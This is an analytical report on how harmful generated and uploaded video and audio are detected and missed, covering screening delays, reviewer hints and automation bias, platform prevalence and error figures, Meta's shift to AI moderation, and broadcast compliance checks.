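The checking time is only part of the delay. If the software checks one frame every T seconds and each check takes c seconds, harm that begins just after a checked frame can stay on screen for:

**Longest exposure = T + c**

If a system samples one frame per second and takes half a second to check it, harmful content can run for up to 1.5 seconds before it is detected. Harm that lasts less than a second may fall between two frames and be missed. McDowell gives the average check time, c, but not the interval between frames, T. An average also doesn't show how long the slowest checks take, and those determine the longest exposures.

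Runway checks the video again before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be harmful in context. This check can catch harm spread across several frames before the video is shared, but the user has already seen it. That delay may matter little when the user asked for a violent scene, but it makes the check too late when a live character persuades a vulnerable user to hurt themselves.

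Half a second leaves no time for human review. If a person needed ten seconds to judge a flagged frame, the stream would have to pause for that long, and nobody can steer a scene or hold a conversation with a ten-second lag. Generating video ahead of time doesn't free up enough time either. Runway's conversational characters take about 37 milliseconds to generate a frame that stays on screen for 42, which gains little time, and the system can't generate a reply to something the user hasn't said yet.

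Reviewing a thousand simultaneous streams live would take a thousand people if each watched one. Human review is more practical when a user asks to publish a video, because the user can wait a few minutes then and people only need to review the videos that the final check flags.

### What developers disclose about live speech

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes similar checks for GPT-Live-1, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's software checks both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call.

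The card doesn't report the delay of these checks or the share of harmful speech they catch. Its test scores measure how safely the model itself responds, and the testers who tried to provoke harmful answers used the model without the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI also built the tests around difficult cases, so readers can't use the scores to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary calls.

It is also unclear which sounds the checks cover. ConductAtlas, summarising OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o, reports that a classifier monitored the streaming output to keep the model to approved voices. The safeguards against violent and erotic speech didn't extend to non-verbal sounds or sound effects. The GPT-Live card doesn't mention whether the newer checks cover them.

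Even a short screening delay matters in speech, because an assistant speaking at 150 words per minute says five words in two seconds, enough to name a medicine and a dose. If the software waits for the end of a sentence, the caller has already heard it, but if it checks sooner, it has to judge unfinished sentences. "You can take both" may be dangerous advice, while "You can take both only if your doctor agrees" is not.

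As with live video, people can review a call only afterwards, and only if the company has a recording or transcript. A reviewer who finds dangerous advice can have the company warn the caller and fix the model, but the caller may already have followed the advice.

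## Showing reviewers which minutes to watch

A screening model may flag a twenty-minute recording because of just five seconds. If the software marks those seconds on the timeline, the reviewer can go straight to them. The marks save time only if the reviewer skips some of the unmarked part, where the model may have missed a problem.

### From segment scores to hints

In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe how Google produces hints for its video moderators. They trained a model on stretches of video that raters had marked as breaking particular policies. The model scores the picture and sound of a fixed-length segment for each policy. To cover a whole video, the software slides this segment along one frame at a time, so a twenty-minute video at 30 frames per second produces about 36,000 overlapping segments.

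The software reduces all these scores to a few marks on the timeline:

1. It chooses the threshold with the highest recall that still keeps precision at 40% or more, a minimum based on user studies. At 40%, reviewers check 2.5 hints for every real violation.
2. It merges marked stretches that lie closer together than 3% of the video's length, which is 36 seconds in a twenty-minute video.
3. It ranks the stretches by their highest score and by how serious the suspected violation is, then shows only the top few.
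4. The reviewer accepts or rejects each one.

These decisions also provide training labels. Without a reject button, Google could only assume that unmarked parts of a video were harmless, although the rater might never have played them. A rejection is much better evidence that a part is harmless.

Reviewers can miss a violation that falls below the threshold or ranks too low. A short segment also can't contain both the heart medicine and the dangerous remedy from the earlier example.

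A hint doesn't need exact boundaries to be useful. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026), a paper on detecting fraud in short videos, sorted a sample of its model's errors. In 41% of them, the model had found the right kind of violation and marked a stretch of video that overlapped it, which is enough to direct a reviewer to it. Another 34% were events without text that the model missed, mostly gestures and QR codes that appeared for less than a second. Reviewers who rely on hints would miss these events too, and the events are easy to overlook even in full playback.

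### Google's test of two kinds of hints

Deodhar and colleagues tested two designs with professional moderators. The first drew each policy's score as a line graph under the video, so raters could jump to the peaks. It covered only seven policies to avoid clutter. The second added the marked segments described above and covered 18 policies.

One expert from a pool of 150 and two generalists from a pool of 400 independently reviewed each video. The experts had no productivity targets and could take their time, so the researchers treated their verdicts as correct and measured the generalists against them. One set of videos came from live traffic, where violations are rare, and the other contained only videos with hints, of which 13% to 20% broke the rules. All changes in the table are relative.

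| Comparison | Videos | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graphs instead of no hints, live traffic | 3,456 | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Marked segments added, live traffic | 2,914 | +10.0% | +5.6% |
| Line graphs instead of no hints, videos with hints | 3,319 | +4.2% | +3.6% |
| Marked segments added, videos with hints | 682 | +7.0% | +14.3% |

The marked segments helped more than the graphs, but some of the gain probably came from covering more policies. For violence, where coverage grew from two policies to nine, recall rose by 35%.

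Deodhar and colleagues don't report absolute recall, which makes the benefit hard to judge. Multiplying the two gains on videos with hints gives a combined relative gain of about 18%. If generalists caught 50% of violations without hints, they would catch 59% with both designs, and if they caught 80%, they would catch 95%. The largest gain is also uncertain, because the 682 videos included only about 90 to 135 violations.

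The line graphs shortened reviews by 14% for violating videos longer than 10 minutes and by 20% for those longer than 30 minutes. Adding marked segments then lengthened reviews by 3%, but raters submitted 24% more segments per video. Deodhar and colleagues report no time saving on harmless videos. If 2% of the videos in a queue break the rules and only those reviews get 20% shorter, the whole queue takes 0.4% less time.

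Google's raters had too little time to play long videos in full, and hints helped them choose better which parts to watch. The experiment doesn't show whether hints would raise recall at a company whose reviewers already play every video in full.

### Hints for livestream recordings

*VideoModerator* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested similar hints on recordings of online shopping livestreams. In a pilot at an e-commerce company, 80 professional moderators spent five days using a timeline with coloured blocks marking suspected violations. Compared with the company's past figures, they reviewed 22% more videos in a given time and their miss rate was 81% lower. The pilot had no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement the timeline caused.

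The later user study had a proper comparison but only 12 participants, two of whom had worked in jobs related to moderation. They used VideoModerator for some videos and an ordinary review tool for others. Besides showing the timeline, VideoModerator grouped similar frames and displayed risky words from the speech. Participants averaged 32.5 seconds per video with VideoModerator and 39.6 seconds without it, and their accuracy was 72% with it and 62% without it.

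People were slower with VideoModerator on three videos. One was a 40-minute game recording. It had so many scenes that people spent longer looking through the frames, though they judged it more accurately. Another was harmless but had been flagged by mistake. People who saw the warning stopped to consider whether it was right, while those who didn't see it decided quickly and did about as well. Such delays would add up in an ordinary queue, where most videos are harmless.

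The videos averaged 8.6 minutes, so a reviewer could play only about 6% of one at normal speed in 32.5 seconds. The study therefore compared two ways of skimming. It also provides little evidence about harmful speech, because most of the violations were visible and participants used the audio display less than the other parts.

### Software that shortens capsule videos

Trials of capsule endoscopy, in which doctors read video from a swallowed camera, measure more precisely what readers miss. Some software shortens the video by hiding images it classifies as normal. *A Current and Newly Proposed Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* reports that an early version, QuickView, cut reading time from 59.8 to 16.3 minutes, but readers using it missed 12% of diagnoses, compared with 1% in ordinary reading.

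Newer software does much better. *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024) followed 133 patients at 14 European centres. One doctor read the full video, and a doctor at another centre read only the images that an AI system had selected, with a box around each suspected lesion. The selection reduced the average number of images to read per video from 28,810 to 1,199. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 242 patients at two UK centres, using a capsule with a camera at each end. The table also includes the six-centre Italian trial by Piccirelli and colleagues. All three trials were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before enrolling patients.

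| Trial | Minutes, full video | Minutes, with software | Missed, full video | Missed, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spada and colleagues | 33.7 | 3.8 | 35.2% of lesions | 12.1% of lesions |
| Mushtaq and colleagues | 38.1 | 18.3 | 14.8% of patients with a diagnosis | 4.7% of patients with a diagnosis |
| Piccirelli and colleagues | 71 (median) | 13 (median) | 9% of patients with a finding | 12% of patients with a finding |

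In two of the trials, doctors were faster and missed less with software than without it. In the third, they were much faster with software and missed about as much.

The software left only two of 364 lesions out of the shortened video in the trial by Spada and colleagues, and three of 161 in the Italian trial. Doctors using the AI in the first trial missed another 42 lesions that were in the shortened video, so reviewers can miss a problem even when the software shows them the right footage.

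Slower playback may explain part of the improvement. Spada and colleagues limited AI-assisted reading to between two and five images per second, compared with ten for the full video, and Mushtaq and colleagues set the corresponding limits at ten and twenty. Shortening a video gives reviewers time to look more carefully at what remains, and a company could use hints in the same way.

As in the Italian trial, the miss rates that Spada and colleagues report may be too low, because the total probably leaves out any lesion that both readers overlooked. For the lesions most likely to bleed, the miss rate fell from 20.3% to 12.2%, but the difference could be due to chance.

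Reviewers save less time when the full video remains available. In the retrospective study *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, software drew boxes around suspected lesions. Reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, and the share of lesions found rose from 86.4% to 98.8%.

For generated audio and video, marking suspect moments is safer than hiding the rest. A doctor can often recognise a lesion from a few silent images, but a reviewer may need the preceding minute to tell a threat from a joke. Reviewers also can't catch anything the model misses in the hidden material.

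### Whether reviewers stop looking elsewhere

Hints can create *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automatic aid too much. Reviewers may accept wrong hints or stop looking where there are none. The effect of the second mistake on recall is easy to calculate:

**Recall with hints = h × a + (1 − h) × u**

Here h is the share of harmful moments that have a hint, a is the share of hinted harmful moments that the reviewer recognises, and u is the share of harmful moments without a hint that the reviewer finds.

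Suppose a reviewer without hints catches 70% of harmful moments. Hints mark 60% of the harmful moments, and the reviewer recognises 90% of those. If the reviewer still finds 70% of the unmarked ones, overall recall rises to 82%. If the hints make the reviewer careless, so that they find only 20% of the unmarked ones, recall drops to 62%, below the 70% without hints. In this example, hints improve recall only if the reviewer finds more than 40% of the unmarked harmful moments.

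Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of automation bias. Raters accepted 35% of hints, close to the 40% that the model was tuned to get right. Of the segments they submitted, raters had found 56% without a hint.

Neither figure is conclusive. If 40 of 100 hints are correct, a rater who accepts 35 may have accepted 35 correct ones, or 20 correct and 15 wrong. Many of the segments in the 56% may have broken policies that never had hints, because Google has hundreds of policies and hints covered only 18. Raters could still have become less watchful for violations of those 18. The rise in recall is better evidence, because it shows that any loss of vigilance was smaller than the benefit of the hints. But recall could have risen overall while falling for harm that hints did not mark, which Deodhar and colleagues did not report separately.

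### How accurate hints need to be

A minimum precision of 40% seems to conflict with a well-known result from research on automation. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled experiments on imperfect aids and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time tends to leave people worse off than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 12 studies and put the limit at 65%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%.

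These percentages measure *reliability*, the share of all cases that the aid gets right. Unlike precision, it gives credit for harmless cases left unmarked (correct rejections):

**Reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases**

Suppose a model scores 1,000 segments, 20 of them harmful, and marks 45, including 18 of the harmful ones. Its precision is 40%, but it also correctly leaves 953 harmless segments unmarked, so its reliability is 97%. The reliability of Google's hints could therefore be far above the 70% limit.

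Like accuracy, though, reliability is a poor guide when harm is rare. For example, Rein and colleagues tested a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft, and it passed when they counted many correct rejections but failed when they counted none.

An aid's precision had no statistically reliable link to how much it helped. Several aids improved performance although only 23% to 47% of their alerts were right. One of these had a precision of 40% and a reliability of 95%. The evidence for the 65% limit is weak, since only two of the 12 studies found any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group.

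Bartlett and McCarley varied the reliability of aids within a single experiment in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's detection, while one that was right 60% of the time did not. This supports the idea that unreliable aids don't help, but it doesn't establish a minimum precision for hints.

Low precision is easier to tolerate when reviewers can reject false hints quickly. *OpenVeil* (2026) describes a tool for hiding people's identities in video datasets. Software drew boxes around suspected people, and a reviewer checked them, removing 1,763 of 6,362 and spending a median of 0.6 seconds per frame. Rejecting a hint in a voice session takes much longer because the reviewer has to listen to the audio. At 40% precision and 20 seconds per hint, finding each real violation takes 50 seconds of listening on average.

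### Experiments with AI findings on screen

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied hints in the review of AI-generated video. Their company, Anoki, makes 15-second product adverts, and AI judges compare each scene with photographs of the real product. Reviewers then accept or reject each finding and add any other problems they notice.

On 60 adverts, most reviewers who saw the findings agreed that the product was wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who reviewed the same adverts without the findings marked an average of 26% of scenes as wrong. One of them marked 19% without the findings, but had marked 57% when reviewing the adverts with them two weeks earlier.

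The AI's findings may have helped reviewers see real defects, or reviewers may just have agreed with the AI. On a separate set of scenes, labelled by people who hadn't seen its output, the product judge flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes, but only 46% of its flags were correct. Reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of its findings. The adverts in that study probably had more defects, which would make more of the findings correct, but the gap between 46% and 75% is more worrying than Google's 35% acceptance at a 40% minimum. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gap comes from over-trust.

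Findings may also offset some of the decline in attention over a long session, though the evidence comes from only one reviewer who worked both with and without them. Without findings, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20, while the time per review fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With findings, the rates for the same adverts were 61% and 59%.

Reviews took longer with the findings, a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9 without them, because reviewers had to vote on every finding and a 15-second advert has almost no playing time to save. Hints on short clips should be judged by whether they improve accuracy.

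Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) show in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* how important it is to play the relevant moment. They asked 917 people to answer questions about videos of up to five minutes. Some had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but false answers in the third.

People who relied on the false answers without watching the relevant part were 29 to 32 percentage points less accurate than people who had no assistant. Those who watched more than half of it were only 5 to 9 points less accurate. Participants chose what to watch, so this difference may partly be because more careful people watched more. Participants' confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the assistant was misleading them.

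### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to make reviewers play a marked stretch before they accept or reject it. Deodhar and colleagues propose requiring this for at least some hints, and the results from Møller and colleagues suggest that it would prevent many errors. Agarwaal and colleagues go further, with software that accepts a review only after nearly all of the advert has played and the reviewer has voted on every finding. The software also asks about every kind of problem, even where the AI found none. In 60 of the 88 reviews where people marked a script problem, the AI judge had found nothing wrong, so software that relied on the judge to decide when to ask about the script would not have asked.

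Reviewers can easily play nearly all of a 15-second advert, but doing the same with long recordings removes most of the time saving. Requiring them to play a few random windows from the unmarked part takes less time. Suppose hints cover two minutes of a twenty-minute session, and the reviewer also plays four random 30-second windows from the other 18 minutes. If the model missed a five-second slur in those 18 minutes, the windows have about a 12% chance of including any of it. That is too low to clear an individual session, but across 10,000 sessions the windows would reveal which kinds of harm the model often misses, at the expense of 333 extra hours of playing.

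The company can measure automation bias by changing the hints on planted recordings. Removing the hint from a harmful recording tests whether reviewers still check minutes the model didn't flag, and adding a false hint to a harmless one tests whether they accept the model's errors. Comparing recall on planted harm with and without hints gives estimates of a and u in the formula above. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which discusses human review of problems flagged by AI monitors, warns that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted recordings should therefore look like the rest of the queue.

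Reviewers could also play the whole recording and enter a verdict before the hints appear, then check the hints and change the verdict if they wish. This protects their first judgement from the model's influence but takes longer than having no hints. If checking the hints takes two minutes per session, the 10,000 twenty-minute sessions would take 3,694 hours instead of 3,361. Using this method for a random 5% of sessions would take about 185 hours. The company could then have a third person check every changed verdict without being told which answer came first.

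Verdicts made without hints are also useful for testing the model. If reviewers mainly check the segments it marks, they will label little of the harm it misses, and a new version trained and tested on their labels could look better than it is. Deodhar and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their model's improvement on labels that raters made without marked segments.

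## Missed harm on video platforms

Google's moderators had no time to play all of a long video, so they used hints to choose which parts to play. Platforms also limit review time in cruder ways, by capping the seconds a moderator can spend on each video and by leaving some reported videos unopened. Some platforms publish estimates of the harmful content they miss, which are the main large-scale figures on the problem.

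### Twenty-five seconds per video

Former TikTok moderators alleged such limits in US lawsuits filed in December 2021 and March 2022. In the first, Candie Frazier alleged that moderators watched three to ten videos at the same time. Her case ended in early 2022 without a settlement. TikTok declined to comment on the second suit.

Ashley Velez and Reece Young brought the second lawsuit. According to WYSU's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of 'extremely disturbing' videos* (2022), they alleged that moderators had at most 25 seconds per video, had to be right more than 80% of the time, and often watched several videos at once to meet their quotas. Moderators chose from about 100 tags, up from 20, and also had to check what was happening in the background. A 12-hour day included an hour for lunch and two 15-minute breaks.

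The limits had apparently tightened by the time of the *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Young and Velez, 2022), which alleges quotas of up to 1,000 videos a day, 15 seconds per video and accuracy targets of up to 90%. But it cites a press investigation for the quota and the 15-second figure, so these may not describe the plaintiffs' own jobs. A thousand videos at 15 seconds each would also take only about four hours, much less than the shift in the earlier account.

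A moderator who spends all 25 seconds on playback can play an eight-second clip three times, but only 42% of a one-minute video and 4% of a ten-minute one. Moderators miss more when they watch several videos at once. In the prison footage experiment described earlier, viewers caught every target event with one screen but only 76% with nine, and the experiment tested only visual detection. A moderator with ten videos open can follow one soundtrack at most, and will probably miss a spoken threat in any of the other nine.

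The accuracy target doesn't measure how much harmful content moderators caught. Young and Velez allege that TikTok compared moderators' tags with those its own staff would have chosen. If more than 80% of reported videos broke no rule, a moderator could meet the original target by approving everything. A moderator who removed a violent video under the wrong tag might be scored lower even though the removal protected viewers.

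### Reports that nobody opens

More recent cases at Meta show stricter rationing, in which no person looks at a reported video at all. These cases come from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts.

In September 2025, someone posted an eight-second video on Instagram, reportedly made with AI, of a woman in a form-fitting dress. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* recounts that Meta's software flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread. Two users then reported it, and one of them appealed when it stayed up. No reviewer saw the video until that user went to the Board. Reviewing it would have taken about 18 seconds, assuming 10 seconds of overhead on top of the playing time.

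The second case involves a video that appears to show a Scottish councillor making an offensive remark about refugees. Two users reported it and both appealed, but Meta's systems never prioritized it for human review, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). The post had fewer than 50 shares. If a platform ranks its review queue by how far posts are likely to spread, reviewers may never see a video that could endanger one person but is unlikely to spread widely.

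The Board picks cases partly for their importance, so they can't show how often this happens. They do show that the recall of a review process has a third factor, besides the recall of the screening model and that of the reviewers:

**Overall recall = share flagged × share of those opened × share of those recognised**

In the earlier example of a million clips, screening and review together caught 765 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If reviewers had time to open only half of the flagged clips, chosen at random, they would catch about 383. The screening model's recall would still be 90%. Opening the highest-scoring clips first would reduce the number of harmful clips they miss.

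In September 2026, the Oversight Board asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). The Board had already asked Meta to invest in better detection tools (Oversight Board, 2026, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*).

### When a reviewer looks and leaves it up

Meta's specialists eventually examined both videos and left both up, but restricted the Instagram video to adults. Meta told the Board that it had no sign that the woman was a real person, and that the video would have broken its rules if she had reported it herself. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended that it treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign that the person impersonated did not consent.

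To settle this case, reviewers needed to know that the woman was real and had not consented. They could not have learned this by watching the recording more carefully. A user who knew her provided that information. For impersonation, a company may gain more by showing reviewers the user's report than by giving them more time with the video.

Meta's specialists decided that the councillor's video was satire with little reach and needed neither removal nor an AI label. In a third case, Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" doesn't cover invented conduct. The Board overturned that decision on 17 September 2026.

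The clearest failure of judgement concerns AI-generated Facebook videos of sports coaches touching young female athletes inappropriately. In *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found that Meta had told users who reported such videos that they broke no rules. Meta reversed its decision after she followed up. Users had already noticed the harm, and the touching is the main subject of the videos, so a reviewer would hardly need hints or slower playback to see it. A company that counted these cases as missed by its screening would try to improve the screening instead of how it judges reported videos.

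### The Christchurch livestream

Livestreams leave even less time for review. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, published the company's account five days later.

The broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and nobody reported it until 29 minutes after it began, 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook removed it.

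The broadcast of the mass shooting didn't trigger Facebook's automatic detection. Rosen said the company had few examples of such attacks to train on, and its software would also have to distinguish them from harmless footage such as livestreamed video games. Facebook gave faster review to reports of suicide in live or recently live videos, but the user who reported the shooting had chosen a different category, so the report didn't qualify.

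In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. So it stopped about 80% of the copies it knew of before anyone could see them. Its recall was lower, because these counts don't include copies that Facebook never found.

People had edited the video or filmed it playing on another screen, and Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. Software that compares pictures can fail on such copies, so Facebook also tried an experimental system that matched the sound. A banned AI-generated clip may likewise be easier to recognise by its soundtrack once someone has cropped or recoloured the picture.

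### Voice chat and podcasts

Platforms have relied heavily on listeners to report abuse in live voice chat. Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* games, introduced software in 2023 that monitors players' speech. In early 2024, the company said the software had led to action against more than two million accounts, and that only about one in five players reported toxic behaviour.

The number of accounts doesn't measure how much abuse the software missed, but the reporting rate gives some idea of how much a company would miss without it. If each listener independently has a 20% chance of reporting an abusive remark, a remark that five people hear has a 67% chance of being reported. A private call with an AI assistant has only one listener, and that person may not realize anything is wrong, for example if the assistant gives dangerous advice in a friendly voice.

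Podcasts stay online, so reviewers can transcribe and search them. In a 2023 study for the Brookings Institution, Valerie Wirtschafter searched transcripts of 36,603 episodes from 79 political podcasts for claims that fact-checkers had rated false or unsubstantiated. About 70% of the podcasts had made at least one such claim. If the episodes averaged an hour, listening to them all would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. The method finds only claims that someone has already checked, and not every false claim breaks a platform's rules, so the study doesn't measure how much harm platforms miss.

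Harmful sound can also accompany a harmless picture. The post about the councillor included a second video, in which a man at a protest appears to chant praise for Antifa, a left-wing, anti-fascist movement. The chant seems to be AI-generated. A transcript would include the words but no evidence that the audio was fake.

### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube estimates how much harm it fails to remove in time by sending reviewers a sample of viewed videos each quarter. It uses the results to calculate its *violative view rate*, the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules.

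When YouTube (2021) first published the figure, it was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. That was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. Taken at face value, a range this narrow would require a simple random sample of about 650,000 videos, which helps explain why Google oversamples suspicious videos and then corrects for the oversampling.

The range is a 95% confidence interval, but YouTube notes that it doesn't account for the quality of the reviewing. If reviewers caught 80% of the violations in the sample and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.17% would mean a true rate of about 0.21%, which is outside the published range. A larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

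The rate excludes spam and livestreams, unless the livestreams have become ordinary videos, so an attack that people watched live would count only through later views of the recording. The rate can also change when the rules change, even if the videos stay the same. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and the rate rose slightly.

Meta also estimates prevalence from samples that people label, and a recent change in its figures is evidence that reviewers' misses distort such estimates. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributes to better reviewer training and changes to the review process. If the true prevalence stayed the same and the new labels are right, the earlier reviews found only about two-thirds of the violations.

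Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes an earlier case in which better training also raised the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook. These figures cover images and text as well as video, and there is no reason to assume that video reviewers miss less.

Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, which could allow much larger samples. But if the models that measure harm miss the same content as the models that remove it, the estimate will leave that content out and the platform will look safer than it is. Having people label a random part of the sample without seeing the model's labels would reveal the problem.

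### Why removal counts don't measure recall

Platforms publish removal figures more prominently than estimates of what they missed. In one quarter covered by Google's *Transparency Report*, automatic systems first flagged 9,126,392 of the YouTube videos that the company removed. Users first flagged 266,797, organisations 63,797 and a government agency one. Automatic systems were therefore first to flag 96.5% of the removed videos, but that percentage would be the same whether YouTube had found nearly all the harmful videos or a tenth of them.

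The automatic share can rise even when a platform finds fewer harmful videos. Suppose 1,000 harmful videos are online, and the platform finds 480 automatically and 20 through user reports. Its automatic share is 96% and its recall is 50%. If users then stop reporting, the automatic share rises to 100% while recall falls to 48%.

Removal totals are just as ambiguous. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, about 9% more per quarter than in the earlier figures. The increase could reflect better detection, stricter rules or more harmful videos.

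The number of views before removal is more informative because it shows how much exposure late detection allows. In the quarter with 9.1 million automatic flags, 55% of the removed videos had no views at all. About 120,000 videos, or 1.27%, had more than 10,000 views each, for a total of at least 1.2 billion views. These figures include only videos that YouTube eventually found.

Outsiders can test recall by looking for harm and checking how much of it the platform has removed. The Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit group, found more than 300 adverts on Facebook and Instagram in 2026 that contained suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The adverts had reached more than 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half of the adverts by 1 September and took down the rest after an alert, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says*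 (2026).

So Meta had caught about half of these adverts without help from the group. This figure is better evidence of what Meta misses than a count of removals, because the group rather than Meta chose where to look. But it doesn't measure Meta's overall recall, because the group could only find adverts that had already run, and Meta may have blocked many others beforehand.

### What published error rates cover

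Platforms also publish figures on mistakes, which mostly concern harmless posts they wrongly removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, meaning that about one in eleven or twelve of its actions was wrong.

In its previous report, Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are compatible. If a platform acts on 1% of posts and 9% of those actions are mistakes, it has wrongly acted on 0.09% of all posts. The smaller figure sounds more reassuring mainly because its denominator includes all the harmless posts.

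The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automatic moderation. Twice a year, Google publishes reports under the Act that cover YouTube. But the Act doesn't define accuracy, so companies can report different measurements as accuracy.

Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 videos and the platform restores 30 of them after appeals. The platform could report an error rate of 3%. Some uploaders never appeal, so the true rate of wrongful removals may be higher. The 3% would also be the same whether the software missed ten harmful videos or ten thousand. To include misses in its error rate, the platform would have to review a sample of the videos it left up.

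### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation companies. By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the share would exceed 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

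In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess, as summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that broke no rules. Some of the remaining "skeleton teams" had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and mistakes had become harder to correct.

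Meta replied that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that people could appeal.

Both sides could be right, because decisions can improve on average while getting worse in some languages or on difficult cases, which are also the cases that employees are most likely to hear about. Appeals may not correct all of those errors. Meta (2026) had promised in March that people would keep playing a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to AI.

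Like the results of Google's hint experiment, Meta's percentages are relative, so they don't show how much harm still gets through. If the AI caught 10% more violations than human reviewers, it would miss 45% of all violations if the reviewers catch 50%, but only 12% if they catch 80%.

The average may also hide large differences between kinds of harm. In March, Meta said its AI had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. If solicitation made up a tenth of the violations that humans found in the later tests, doubling the amount of solicitation caught would account for the entire 10% gain, even if the AI was no better than people at finding anything else.

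Neither side's claims are specific to video. A model could do better than people on text and still images but worse on a ten-minute recording, especially if it is given only a few frames and a transcript. The comparison also depends on how much time the human reviewers had. A model that outperforms a reviewer who has 25 seconds per video may still miss harm that the same reviewer would catch by watching the whole video.

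To settle the question for video, Meta would have to give the AI and its usual reviewers the same recordings, including some that neither had flagged. Other reviewers, who had not seen either verdict, would play each recording in full with sound to establish the right answer. Meta should report recall and false alarms separately by length, language and kind of harm, with distributed harm as its own category. Testing the employees' account would require similar evidence from before and after the staff cuts, such as how many reported videos nobody opened and how many wrongful removals stood after an appeal.

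Such a test would be large but feasible for a company of Meta's size. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of harmful videos and the AI catches 77%, a relative gain of 10%. If each were tested on a separate set of recordings, Meta would need about 620 harmful videos per set for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Testing both on the same recordings would usually require fewer. If 0.17% of videos were harmful, finding 620 by random sampling would mean reviewing about 365,000, so Meta would probably have to oversample suspicious videos, as Google does.

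## Missed harm in broadcasting

A television channel transmits at most 24 hours of material a day, so a broadcaster can have someone watch every recorded programme before it airs. Harmful material still gets broadcast, and the UK regulator, Ofcom, often publishes broadcasters' explanations of how this happened. These explanations give much more detail about why individual checks fail than the figures video platforms publish.

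### How broadcasters check their output

Before a recorded programme airs, a producer or compliance specialist usually watches it and writes edit notes, which list the times where something needs cutting, muting or a second opinion. An editor makes the changes, and someone should then check the finished version. Music stations handle many more short items, so they often rely on *radio edits*, versions of songs with the swearing removed. The industry body Radiocentre clears the scripts of some radio adverts in advance.

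Some broadcasters delay live programmes by a few seconds so that a producer can cut a word before the audience hears it. The delay has to be longer than the producer takes to recognise the word and press a button. This can work for swearing, but a few seconds isn't long enough to check whether an accusation is true. Radio listeners rarely notice the delay, but in a live conversation with an AI assistant it would add a long pause before every reply.

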